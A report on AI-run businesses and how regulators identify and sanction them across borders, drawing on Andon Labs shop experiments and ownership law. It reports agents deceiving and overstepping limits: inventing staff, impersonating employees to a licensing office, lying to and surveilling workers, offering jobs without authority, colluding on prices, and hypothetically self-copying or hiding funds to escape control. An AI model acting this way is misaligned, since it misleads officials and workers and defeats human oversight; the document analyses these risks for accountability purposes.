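# AI-run businesses across borders: identifying, tracing and sanctioning companies that no human controls

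## How regulators find a company, and what changes when AI runs it

In an AI-run business, one or more AI agents make the daily decisions, whoever owns the business. An AI agent is software that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. In a business, it might set prices, order stock, answer customers and pay suppliers. Legislators in Delaware and Argentina are considering company forms designed for such businesses.

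A company cannot be arrested, so regulators mostly reach it through people. *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (Benedict, 2025) lists the assumptions behind this approach: regulators can identify whoever makes the decisions, the law can compel those people to comply, and enforcement happens inside a defined territory. An AI-run business that operates in several countries could weaken all three assumptions at once, and how much would depend on which humans are still involved.

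### From the register to a person

The search for a company usually starts at a register, the official list on which a company must appear to exist. Registers used to accept most of what founders wrote without checking it, but Britain recently ended this practice. Since 18 November 2025, Companies House, the British registry, has required anyone who becomes a director to prove their identity, typically with a passport or driving licence (Companies House, 2025). The same requirement applies to a "person with significant control", roughly the British term for a beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company. A year later, around 90% of live companies had completed the process, according to *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026). Missing the deadline is an offence, and *Three directors fined in first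 identity verification prosecutions* (Young, 2026) reported the first court cases.

A passport check establishes that a director exists and is who she claims to be, but it cannot establish that she decides anything. A nominee (someone who lends their name as owner or director without real control) passes it as easily as a founder. Companies House's expectation that the checks will show "who is really behind a company" therefore seems too strong. At the launch, the registry also postponed checks on companies that serve as directors of other companies.

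A company's name on a register is of little use until somebody can deliver court papers to the company. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, every corporation must keep a registered agent in the state, with an office or a fixed location there, who accepts legal papers and forwards them. "Agent" here means a person or a firm, not an AI agent. A virtual office alone does not meet the requirement. The corporation must also give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person who may receive messages. Delaware therefore already requires a human contact, but that person can be an employee or a "designated agent" and does not have to control the firm.

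A Delaware corporation that loses its registered agent and does not appoint another forfeits its charter, and lawsuits against it are then served on the Secretary of State. The state supervises registered agents only lightly. The Division of Corporations warns users of its public list of agents that the state does not regulate them, although state law lets the Secretary of State ask a court to bar dishonest ones.

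Banks and some other firms must also verify who a customer is before serving them, through what are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks. When a company opens an account, a bank will typically ask for its incorporation papers, identity documents for the people who will operate the account, and the names of the beneficial owners. The bank then watches for payments that don't fit the business the customer described. Its file can be more useful to an investigator than the register because it links a name to money, and because the bank can stop a payment.

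The chain is supposed to end at someone who can answer questions, pay a fine or go to prison. In *The Rights Monster*, a working paper against legal personhood for AI, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) worry about this link. As Markovic (2026) summarises their case in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, a company made up only of software faces a fine or dissolution at worst, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Suppose a breach earns £1 million, the chance of getting caught is one in ten and the fine is £5 million. The expected fine is £500,000, so the breach is profitable. A human manager would also have to weigh a one-in-ten chance of prosecution, and may well decide against the breach.

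The argument probably overstates the change, since few corporate offences end in prison even when humans run the firm. It also applies in full only where there is no human to prosecute, which is not true of every AI-run business.

### Three degrees of AI-run business

In a *supervised* firm, an AI agent manages the business, and humans own it and can stop it. Such firms already exist. Regulators can still trace the firm from the register to a real person, the owner, who can switch the agent off and has something to lose. The law has also begun to prevent defendants from blaming the AI. Markovic notes that under a California statute in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. Britain's data protection regulator takes a similar position. In *AI agents*, Neely (2026) quotes one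 of its directors saying that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Both positions are useful only after someone has found the defendant.

An *absentee* firm has an owner on paper, but the owner is passive or a nominee, and the AI agent acts freely within its initial instructions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical start-up whose founder uses a team of AI agents instead of staff, gives them initial instructions, and leaves them to act without human oversight. According to the paper, it is hard to say whether a court would hold the founder liable for the agents' actions. An absentee firm requires no new law and little new technology. Most published descriptions are thought experiments, but that is only weak evidence that no such firms exist, since a firm hiding behind a nominee would be unlikely to disclose it.

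In the *uncontrolled* case, software holds money and operates without any living person who can direct or stop it. This remains hypothetical for AI agents that run a real business. The closest existing examples are blockchain programs that hold funds and that nobody can alter, but those follow fixed rules and do not choose what to do next. ECGI's *Personhood for AI Coming to a Jurisdiction Near You*, an essay on corporate law, describes a "rare few" organisations as almost fully autonomous in operations, management and ownership, though "almost" leaves open the possibility that a person could still shut them down.

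Benedict wrote in June 2025 that autonomous organisations capable of sophisticated operations "aren't here yet", based partly on a simulated software company in which the best AI agent finished only 24% of its tasks. Agents have improved a great deal since, so that evidence is out of date. In November 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cited research from the AI developer Anthropic for the possibility that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If they can, whether a business ends up uncontrolled depends less on the AI's skill than on whether someone chooses, or carelessly allows, the last human to leave the company.

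### Monitoring, identification and sanctioning

Proposals for dealing with such firms often run together tasks that can succeed or fail separately.

Monitoring means seeing what a company does. AI agents can leave far more of a record than human managers, who make many of their decisions in conversation. But prosecutors who need to show what a company intended would have to search an agent's reasoning logs, which Markovic reports could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. Even perfect monitoring may not reveal who is behind an activity. For example, anyone can watch money leave a public blockchain address without knowing whose address it is.

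Identifying who is responsible for an AI-run business's action takes two steps. Investigators must trace the action to a particular AI agent, then trace that agent to its principal, the person or company that it acts for and that is legally responsible for it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains why the first step is difficult. Anyone who holds an agent's files or access keys can copy them indefinitely, and nothing cryptographic distinguishes one copy from another. Many organisations make the step harder by running agents on shared access keys, so a log may show which key was used but not which agent used it. The paper cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations do this, while only 21.9% give agents their own identity.

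For a regulator, tracing an agent to the person or company it acts for arguably matters more than identifying the agent itself. If a thousand copies all work for one company, it makes little difference which of them sent a misleading email. Finding who is responsible is a legal problem as much as a technical one. Blycha and colleagues argue that existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company to tie agents' actions to human owners. Even if regulators knew exactly who had acted, they would still need to monitor agents because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave.

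Sanctioning means imposing a penalty that leaves the offender worse off. A regulator can fail at this even when it sees everything the offender does and knows exactly who the offender is.

### What a border does to each task

The dispute between Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and 4chan, an American message board, shows that a company can be easy to identify and still refuse to pay a foreign regulator's fines. The case doesn't involve AI, the site is public, and the company is known and has a lawyer who responds to Ofcom. When Ofcom provisionally imposed a £20,000 fine in August 2025, the lawyer replied that the regulator's notices "create no legal obligations in the United States", according to The Express Tribune's *4chan refuses UK online safety fines* (2025). The company then sued in a federal court in Washington to stop Ofcom from enforcing British law against it there, according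 to Hugo's *4chan Challenges Ofcom’s Jurisdiction under the UK’s Online Safety Act*. Ofcom later imposed a £450,000 fine for missing age checks, along with smaller fines, and Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* reported that 4chan refused to pay.

4chan was not the only company fined under this law. Ofcom has counted 16 fines against six companies, totalling nearly £4 million, and several are not yet due. When the total was nearly £3 million, much of it was unpaid, according to City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*.

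Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains why fines are harder to collect from companies without British assets. If a company has assets in Britain, the regulator gets a court judgment that the fine is a debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell property. If it has none, the regulator often has to engage foreign law enforcement agencies and private specialists to look for people and assets. Success may then depend on whether a foreign court will recognise the British judgment and whether there is an identifiable individual to receive the papers. Ofcom adds that some firms deliberately incorporate where registration requires little information. In the worst cases of continuing breach, a court can order internet providers to block a site within Britain, but nobody in Britain can shut it down worldwide.

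In criminal cases, states can also use mutual legal assistance. A designated authority in one country sends a formal request to its counterpart in another. The counterpart checks the request against the treaty and its own country's law, obtains any court order it needs, and sends back the evidence or freezes the account. Many treaties require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. The process commonly takes months, and the request must identify a particular person, server or account. Regulators with only civil powers often cannot use this process and depend instead on cooperation agreements with their foreign counterparts.

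A border therefore affects monitoring, because the logs sit on a foreign server; identification, because the register is foreign and perhaps nearly empty; and sanctioning, because the money is in a foreign bank. A business can also register in one country, rent servers in another, sell in a third and bank in a fourth. Otsuka and colleagues compared the European Union, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore and concluded that these jurisdictions disagree about what problem the regulation of AI identity is meant to solve. A record that investigators in one country expect to find may therefore never have existed in another.

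Human fraudsters have long used layers of foreign companies, and AI seems mainly to make this faster and cheaper. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, as Markovic retells it, thousands of AI-run companies are registered in the Marshall Islands and trade in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges at once, moves assets to sister companies and forms new ones to hold them. Nobody has observed this, but each step is ordinary corporate paperwork, and the process for stopping it is as slow as correspondence between ministries.

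### One complaint, four countries

An AI agent runs the day-to-day business of Tern Heaters, an invented firm with a Delaware charter, servers in Singapore, customers in Britain and a bank account in Switzerland. A woman in Leeds buys a heater, and the plug melts. The agent refuses her a refund and keeps selling the model. She complains to her council's trading standards office, which enforces consumer law.

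The officer who takes the case can do some of the monitoring from Leeds by ordering a heater and having a laboratory test it. Finding out whether the AI agent had already received other reports of melted plugs is harder, because the logs are in Singapore and the hosting company there doesn't have to answer a letter from an English council. She puts that aside and turns to identification. The website gives the company's name, the Delaware register lists its registered agent, and the registered agent forwards her letter to the person Tern named as its contact.

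If Tern is a supervised firm, the contact works for the owner. The owner reads the letter, takes the heater off sale and pays the refund without a foreign court becoming involved, partly because the next letter might be addressed to her personally.

Suppose instead that Tern is an absentee firm. The contact is a man who lends his name for a small fee and passes the letter to an email address that the agent reads. The agent refunds the woman in Leeds, which closes her complaint, and keeps selling. The officer persists and wins a fine in a British court. The Swiss bank did its KYC checks properly, but the genuine passport in its file belongs to the nominee. A Swiss court might freeze the account if a request arrives in time with the right details, but the agent can empty it in seconds. The officer can pursue the nominee, but he has little money and doesn't know how to stop the software.

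Now suppose that the founder has died without leaving anyone the passwords, and the AI agent has moved the takings from the bank into cryptocurrency that only it can spend. No human now controls Tern. The registered agent gets no reply from its contact, gives the required thirty days' notice and files its resignation. Thirty days later, with no successor appointed, Delaware declares the charter forfeited. Any further court papers go to the Secretary of State, who has nobody to forward them to. No bank holds the company's money, so none can freeze it. An authority in Singapore could order the hosting company there to switch off the servers, but the AI agent could rent others. A British court might have the site blocked in Britain, but the heaters would stay on sale everywhere else, even though the company had lost its charter.

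## Shops run by AI agents: what they do and which humans remain

The best documented AI-run businesses are small shops, and Andon Labs in San Francisco is responsible for most of them. It tests AI models by giving them real businesses to manage and publishing what goes wrong. All of its shops are supervised firms, since humans own them and can stop them. They show which parts of running a business an agent can already handle, and which still need a person whom a regulator could find.

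### Project Vend

Project Vend began in early 2025 in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claudius, an agent running on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from staff on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web, but its email tool sent no real emails. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, played the wholesaler.

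This first phase lasted about a month, according to Al-Sibai, and it lost money. Anthropic reported that Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that costs $15 online, sold metal cubes below cost, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Claudius also claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. An investigator who asked Claudius how the business had made its contracts could have received a detailed but false answer.

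Other agents invented people too. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven agent-run vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. One agent agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When a founder asked another agent who set its prices, it described a pricing and finance team. He asked for names, and it gave him four invented ones, including a compliance officer called Maria Chen. So a regulator probably can't rely on what an AI-run business says about who is responsible for it, and needs records that the agent did not write.

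The second phase went better. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, December 2025) describes an upgrade to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and new machines in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also made a second agent, Seymour Cash, Claudius's boss, but Cash seems to have helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled.

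The agents were still poor at noticing when something was illegal. They were ready to agree a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until a member of staff told them that a 1958 American law forbids it. Claudius offered someone a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire. A customer also persuaded it that an employee named Mihir had won election as chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take the post back. In each case a human noticed in time. Anthropic also gave Claudius no means of payment, so it had to go through a human before buying anything.

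These customers were mostly colleagues having fun. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal were harder on a machine in their newsroom and talked it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). But Andon Labs now says that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a company post.

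### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved from fridges to a shop. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to an AI agent called Luna, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, had instructions to turn a profit. It found painters and contractors, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April and sells goods including books, games and candles. Luna kept ordering candles and struggled with staff schedules from the start.

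Publicity for Andon Market overstated the role of Luna, its AI agent. The founders signed the lease and put up the money, and Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, so the label "AI-owned" looks like marketing. The shop's website called it San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique" above a slogan signed "Luna, Owner", and Luna also described itself as the owner in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) reported that Luna had taken "complete control".

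How much Luna decides is harder to establish. In *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's name, the agent reports making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asking "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. The post replied to a request for logs of human and AI decisions, but the agent's own description is a poor substitute for logs, especially after the Maria Chen episode. In an *IEEE Spectrum* interview quoted by Slashdot, the shop's clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions, though he also calls it a "decent manager". An SFGate reporter who visited the shop wrote that humans had to rubber-stamp every decision.

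The clearest evidence of which decisions people keep comes from a dismissal in August 2026. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna, the AI store manager, had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna issued warnings and then recommended the dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, though the headline *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) suggests that Luna did it alone. If the worker sued, the natural defendant would be Andon Labs, the employer. Luna probably makes most of the routine decisions, but people keep at least some of the decisions that could end up in court.

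By mid-September, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. The real loss may well be larger, because the $40,000 drop probably leaves out some costs. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and wages for two full-time workers would add tens of thousands more. But Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that, according to the store lead, the staff were not pushing sales. That makes the shop weak evidence of what an agent could earn for an owner who badly wanted the money.

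*AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an OECD entry in an international database of AI incidents, lists worse behaviour: lies about the store's actions, surveillance of employees and an attempt, caused by system errors, to hire someone in Afghanistan. The entry calls for some caution because an AI wrote the summary and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

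### A café and fifteen web shops

The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. According to Daily Sabah, Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they said the eggs would probably explode.

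PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,660, in two weeks. The headline overstates the café's success. PBS later reported total sales of just over $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of an original budget of more than $21,000, although much of the spending was on one-off setup costs.

Mona impersonated two employees in emails to the city's alcohol licensing office, so an official who followed up would have reached two real people who had not written them. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, a post drawing on Andon Labs' own account, Willison (2026) notes that Mona also obtained a police permit without BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes commonly use. Willison objects that such experiments take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. They also create a problem for regulators, because a permit office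 may be one of the few places where an AI-run business has to give a name, and some of the names Mona used in Stockholm were misleading.

The newest results come from businesses without premises. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most money in the real world. By early December 2026, Andon Labs listed 15 web shops, all of which had lost money. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, an average of about $183 per shop. Shop names such as Nolan Drawing Office and Same Day Funeral Programs don't indicate that an AI is in charge.

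Agents do much better in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, built by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year, paying daily fees and dealing with suppliers who try to cheat it. The score is an average over five runs. In August 2026 Andon Labs had three models run competing machines on the same simulated street, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Much of the gap may exist because a new web shop has to find its customers, while a simulation supplies them.

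Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models in the August test, which could email one another under pseudonyms, began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Price-fixing between real competitors is a crime in the United States. An investigator who found such emails between real shops would first have to work out which agent was behind each pseudonym, and then who owned that agent.

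Andon Labs has run nearly all of these experiments so far, and it publishes its failures. That may change, because in September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to AI agents with access to email, a phone, a browser and banking. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. According to technews, Andon Labs expects large numbers of unattended businesses to cause more accidents and wants strong automated monitoring in place first.

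### What the humans supplied

An agent can choose which candles a shop sells without being a legal person, but renting the shop, opening a bank account and employing someone require one. In San Francisco, humans or their company did all three. The table shows who supplied what in Andon Labs' two physical shops, and whether each item would lead a regulator to someone.

| What the business needs | Who supplied it | Could a regulator reach a person through it? |
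|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Andon Labs, in San Francisco | Yes. The company has two publicly named founders. |
| Lease | The founders, in San Francisco | Yes. The landlord knows who signed. |
| Bank account | The founders funded it and gave Luna a card | Yes, through the bank's KYC file. |
| Licences | Mona obtained several of the café's permits | Not reliably. Mona wrote to one office as two of its employees. |
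| Employment contracts | Andon Labs, in San Francisco | Yes. Workers know who formally employs them. |
| Power to stop the agent | Andon Labs | Yes, and that person can also end the harm. |

This makes it almost trivial to identify the people behind Andon Labs. *Andon Labs*, a page on the website of Y Combinator, one of the company's investors, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" but also names the people behind the company. The table is more useful as a list of what someone would have to fake or do without to run a similar business undetected.

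The bank account is probably the best link of the six. But a nominee could open it, sign the lease and appear as the employer, and those rows of the table would still be marked "yes".

The workers can give investigators only limited evidence. They can describe what the agent told them to do, and in San Francisco they can name the company that employs them. But according to Fortune, an agent advertised the café's jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers. An employee hired this way by an absentee firm might never have spoken to a human boss.

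A web shop can do without a lease and staff, and many kinds of online trade require no special licence. That leaves three of the six: the legal entity, the bank account and the power to stop the agent. An inspector who doubts Andon Market's paperwork can visit the shop and ask the clerk, but Nolan Drawing Office has no premises to visit.

Unlike the other links, the power to stop an agent is a practical ability, and no register records who has it. Andon Labs has it for now. Its staff have threatened a misbehaving agent with replacement or permanent shutdown, and the company reported in August 2025 that no agent had refused to be shut down. This power would be much less certain if an agent could copy itself onto other servers.

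### Agents with no known operator

There seems to be no public record of an AI agent that has traded for long without an identifiable operator. Agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets are the obvious candidates, because creating a wallet requires no bank and no identity check. But the best-known of them, Truth Terminal, was built by Andy Ayrey, who has talked about it openly. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on X. It received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024 and became famous for promoting a cryptocurrency. The developers of some other crypto agents use pseudonyms, so an investigator would have only a username, though presumably there is still a person behind it.

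This is only mildly reassuring. Truth Terminal and Andon Market are well documented because their creators wanted attention. An operator who wanted to avoid attention would choose an ordinary web shop over a boutique with a talking AI manager, and would not invite journalists.

The losses suggest that agents are still bad at running honest shops, which have to find customers and deliver something worth the price. That is not very reassuring either, because a shop that takes payments and sends nothing needs much less skill, and at about $183 a shop, somebody could afford to try a great many.

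Supervised trials also show little about how an agent behaves when nobody answers it, because someone at Andon Labs usually does. An accidental exception occurred in 2025, when Andon Labs handled refunds by hand and its staff were once slow to respond while customers were asking for their money. The agent acting as chief executive, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, treated the delay as a catastrophe. It filled its reasoning with phrases like "payment system annihilated" and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. Newer models might well stay calmer, but the agent had no way to pay the refunds itself, so the customers still had to wait for a human to respond.

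## Companies whose ownership chain ends in software

Even a web shop usually needs a bank account, and the bank will ask who ultimately owns the business. Most countries' rules on this follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that has fought money laundering since 1989. Under those standards, one company can own another, but the beneficial owner must be a natural person. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) quotes a World Bank study that gives the reason, which is that "ownership by a legal person is itself always controlled by a natural person", but an AI-run business could make that false.

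### The FATF test

A bank applies the test in three steps and moves to the next step only if it has found nobody or still has doubts. *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (Knobel, 2026) sets out the order of the steps. Andres Knobel leads beneficial ownership research at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group.

The bank starts with ownership and looks for anyone who holds a controlling interest, typically 25% of the shares. The stake can be held through other companies. Someone who owns half of a firm that owns 60% of the customer has an indirect stake of 30%.

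If nobody qualifies, the bank looks for control by other means. These means could include special voting rights or a power of attorney, according to Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022). LoPucki adds the case of a shareholder who follows someone else's instructions out of loyalty or fear.

If that fails too, the bank records the natural person who holds the position of senior managing official, usually the chief executive. This gives the bank a name for its file but does not make that person a beneficial owner.

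Suppose Marram Lamps, an invented online lamp shop, applies for an account. Marram Holdings owns all of its shares, and Marram Group, an American limited liability company, owns all of Marram Holdings. The founder of Marram Group has left, nobody has replaced her as owner, and an AI agent manages all three companies.

The ownership step returns nobody. The bank follows the shares from Lamps to Holdings to Group, and there the chain stops.

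The bank also checks for control by means other than ownership. The agent chooses the suppliers and approves the payments, but it is not a natural person, so the bank cannot record it as the controller. If the founder kept the password that lets her rewrite the agent's instructions, she arguably controls all three companies, although no share register or contract would show it. To find her, the bank would have to ask who can change or stop the software, which is not a standard question. If she gave up the password, the bank finds nobody at this step either.

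That leaves the senior managing official, and Marram's most senior manager is the agent. The bank could work down the hierarchy until it reached a human, but that would be a part-time packer who takes orders from the agent and could give very little beyond her name.

Under FATF standards, a bank that cannot complete these checks must refuse the account, so the test stops Marram if it answers honestly. LoPucki pointed out in 2018 that disclosure rules would force a company like this either to admit that software controls it or to falsely report a human. The companies that admit it are probably the ones regulators have least reason to worry about.

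Registers have often been less strict than banks. *Beneficial Ownership Verification* (Knobel, 2021) lists what goes wrong when nobody verifies the entries, including more than 300,000 companies that claimed to have no beneficial owner. An AI-run company that made the same claim would hardly have stood out.

### Knobel's empty concept

Knobel thinks AI could make the concept of beneficial ownership "increasingly obsolete". In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), he traces the change through six stages of a shoe business. An artisan first sells shoes in his own name, then forms a company that he owns directly, so an ordinary list of shareholders identifies him. In the third stage he puts a second company between himself and the business, and from then on investigators need beneficial ownership records. In the fourth he hides behind offshore companies, trusts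 and directors that are themselves companies. In the fifth, AI designs the scheme and supplies false identities, including passport images, but a human still collects the profits. In the last stage, some jurisdiction lets AI agents form companies themselves, and no human is left behind the business.

Knobel also describes how a user could come close to the last stage by accident. The user asks an agent to design the most appealing shoe, and the agent decides to sell shoes to find out whether it has succeeded. It might form a company by pretending to be human, or buy an "off the shelf" company, one registered in advance for resale. The user may own no part of the company and may not know it exists.

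He presents companies without humans as mostly hypothetical, though he adds that some may already exist because nobody may be checking.

Some companies that seem to have no human owner are still controlled by a person. Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025), also by Knobel, describes two companies that own each other. No human appears in the ownership chain, but John, who set them up, still signs the contracts and manages the bank accounts, so he is the beneficial owner. A person who programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another is also its beneficial owner. Knobel finds the question harder when the AI takes decisions that even its developers cannot predict, explain or control. He argues that a founder with no technical background who simply paid for the service could not then reasonably count as the beneficial owner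 on the basis of control.

Unpredictability seems the wrong test of control, though. The owner of an ordinary firm cannot predict every decision her chief executive makes, but she still controls the firm if she can dismiss him. If control means the power to stop or redirect the agent, the founder of an absentee firm remains its beneficial owner however little she understands the software. A firm has no beneficial owner only when nobody holds that power. Knobel's problem is therefore probably narrower than he suggests, although it is no easier to detect.

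Knobel's remedies have become more ambitious. In May 2025 he argued that the definition of a beneficial owner should cover people who benefit from a company as well as those who own or control it. Colombia already takes account of benefits such as the right to receive dividends. Registers would then need to collect details of bank accounts, dividends and other payments, which would reveal a founder who had given up her shares but still received the profits. But he would include any human who benefits "in some way", which could cover Marram's packer, who draws a wage, or the developer that charges for the AI model. A definition limited to profits would avoid this, but it would miss a company whose agent reinvests everything.

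By August 2025 Knobel was proposing a blunter rule, that every company should have at least one human who is liable for it. Hoel and Aguirre also call for a responsible human. In Knobel's version, a country could require this person to live there and to appear at a bank or police station, and could have a licensed professional confirm the meeting. The check would be repeated whenever the company changed owners, since otherwise an AI agent could buy a ready-made company. Knobel would also suspend remote company formation until officials can tell real applicants from AI-generated video. That would be a large reversal for the European Union, which requires member states to offer online formation for at least some private companies.

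In September 2026 Knobel went further and proposed replacing limited liability with liability in proportion to ownership. A shareholder with 10% of a company that left £1 million of debts would owe £100,000. He argues that because people can vote and receive dividends without appearing in a beneficial ownership register, companies register their owners truthfully only if they want to or fear a penalty. If owners had to pay a company's debts, its creditors would care who they were. This might well improve the records of ordinary companies. At Marram, however, the whole debt would pass up the chain to Marram Group, which has no owner to pay it.

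### A company with no members

Marram Group's lack of an owner is based on a real legal argument. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, suggested that American law might already allow software to run a business on its own account. His argument relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called "members". A private contract, the operating agreement, determines how an LLC makes decisions, and the statutes leave the contract's content largely to the founders.

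Bayern reasons that an LLC's operating agreement could commit the company to follow a software system's decisions, and could remain in force after the last member had left. The LLC is already a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue. The software would direct it without needing any legal rights of its own. Laws against AI personhood, which Idaho and Utah have according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, might therefore not apply to the arrangement.

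The argument is much weaker for corporations. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* notes that the law requires corporate managers to be natural persons but lets companies or other legal persons manage noncorporate firms.

Statutes commonly dissolve an LLC that has no members, and this is the main difficulty for Bayern. The Delaware Code requires dissolution unless an exception applies. One exception gives the last member's personal representative 90 days, or another period set in the operating agreement, to agree to continue the company and admit a new member. That fits the ordinary case Technical.ly mentions, in which all the partners have died. The exception is hard to read as permission to continue indefinitely without members, because it requires a new member to join.

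Other states' laws give Bayern's argument more support. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute, also allows a company 90 days without members, but *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) interprets this limit as a default that the operating agreement can change. Virginia's statute has no default limit. One permissive state might be enough, since American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that chartered it. Even after dissolution, a company can still hold property and go to court during a winding-up period that can last for years.

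Bayern responds at most length to Matthew Scherer, whose *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) argues that a company with no members stops being an LLC, because New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Scherer also expects judges to reject the arrangement as absurd. Bayern replies that the same New York statute lets an LLC survive for a time without members, so the definition cannot settle the matter.

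That deals with the definition but not really with the absurdity. A judge could accept a temporary gap while heirs sort out an estate and still refuse a permanent one for the benefit of software. Bayern responds by asking how the question would reach a judge. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover who owns it and sue. Bayern doubts they have suffered any legal wrong and cannot see what a court would do with the house. The example shows why judges might hesitate to undo old transactions. It gives less reason to think they would let the company continue if a state asked them to dissolve it, and Bayern accepts that a state could ask.

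Bayern (2019) makes his strongest point, which does not depend on dissolution rules, in a post for the University of Oxford's law faculty. He asks whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. The second company has members on paper, but they can do almost nothing. If he is right, requiring every company to have a member, as the single-member rule in Delaware's draft law for AI-managed companies might do, would add a member at the top of Marram's chain without putting anyone in charge.

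### LoPucki's warning

Bayern mainly examines what the statutes allow, while Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, considers who would take advantage of them. He uses "algorithmic entity" to mean a legal entity with no human controller, and he expects such entities to do best in crime because they cannot be imprisoned and can copy themselves and sacrifice the copies. A company would also give the software a respectable identity, so people could deal with it without knowing it was software.

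LoPucki doubts that any one government could prevent software from controlling companies. American states earn money by selling company charters, so they have little reason to question applicants closely, and companies can move from one legal system to another. In his survey of eight jurisdictions, only China and Japan meaningfully restricted such moves. He argues that a ban would do little until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted it.

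LoPucki also cites evidence that anonymity was easy to buy. Researchers led by J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that form companies for clients, in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. In a small test of his own, LoPucki filed a Delaware corporation's 2016 annual report without naming a director. The state took his payment and continued to list the corporation as in good standing.

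Both tests are old, and human criminals can exploit the same weaknesses, so they are poor evidence that algorithmic entities would flourish, though better evidence that nobody would notice one. LoPucki was also too optimistic about the software. He reported that most commentators thought the algorithms of 2018 were advanced enough to run profitable businesses, but Andon Labs' web shops were still losing money in 2026.

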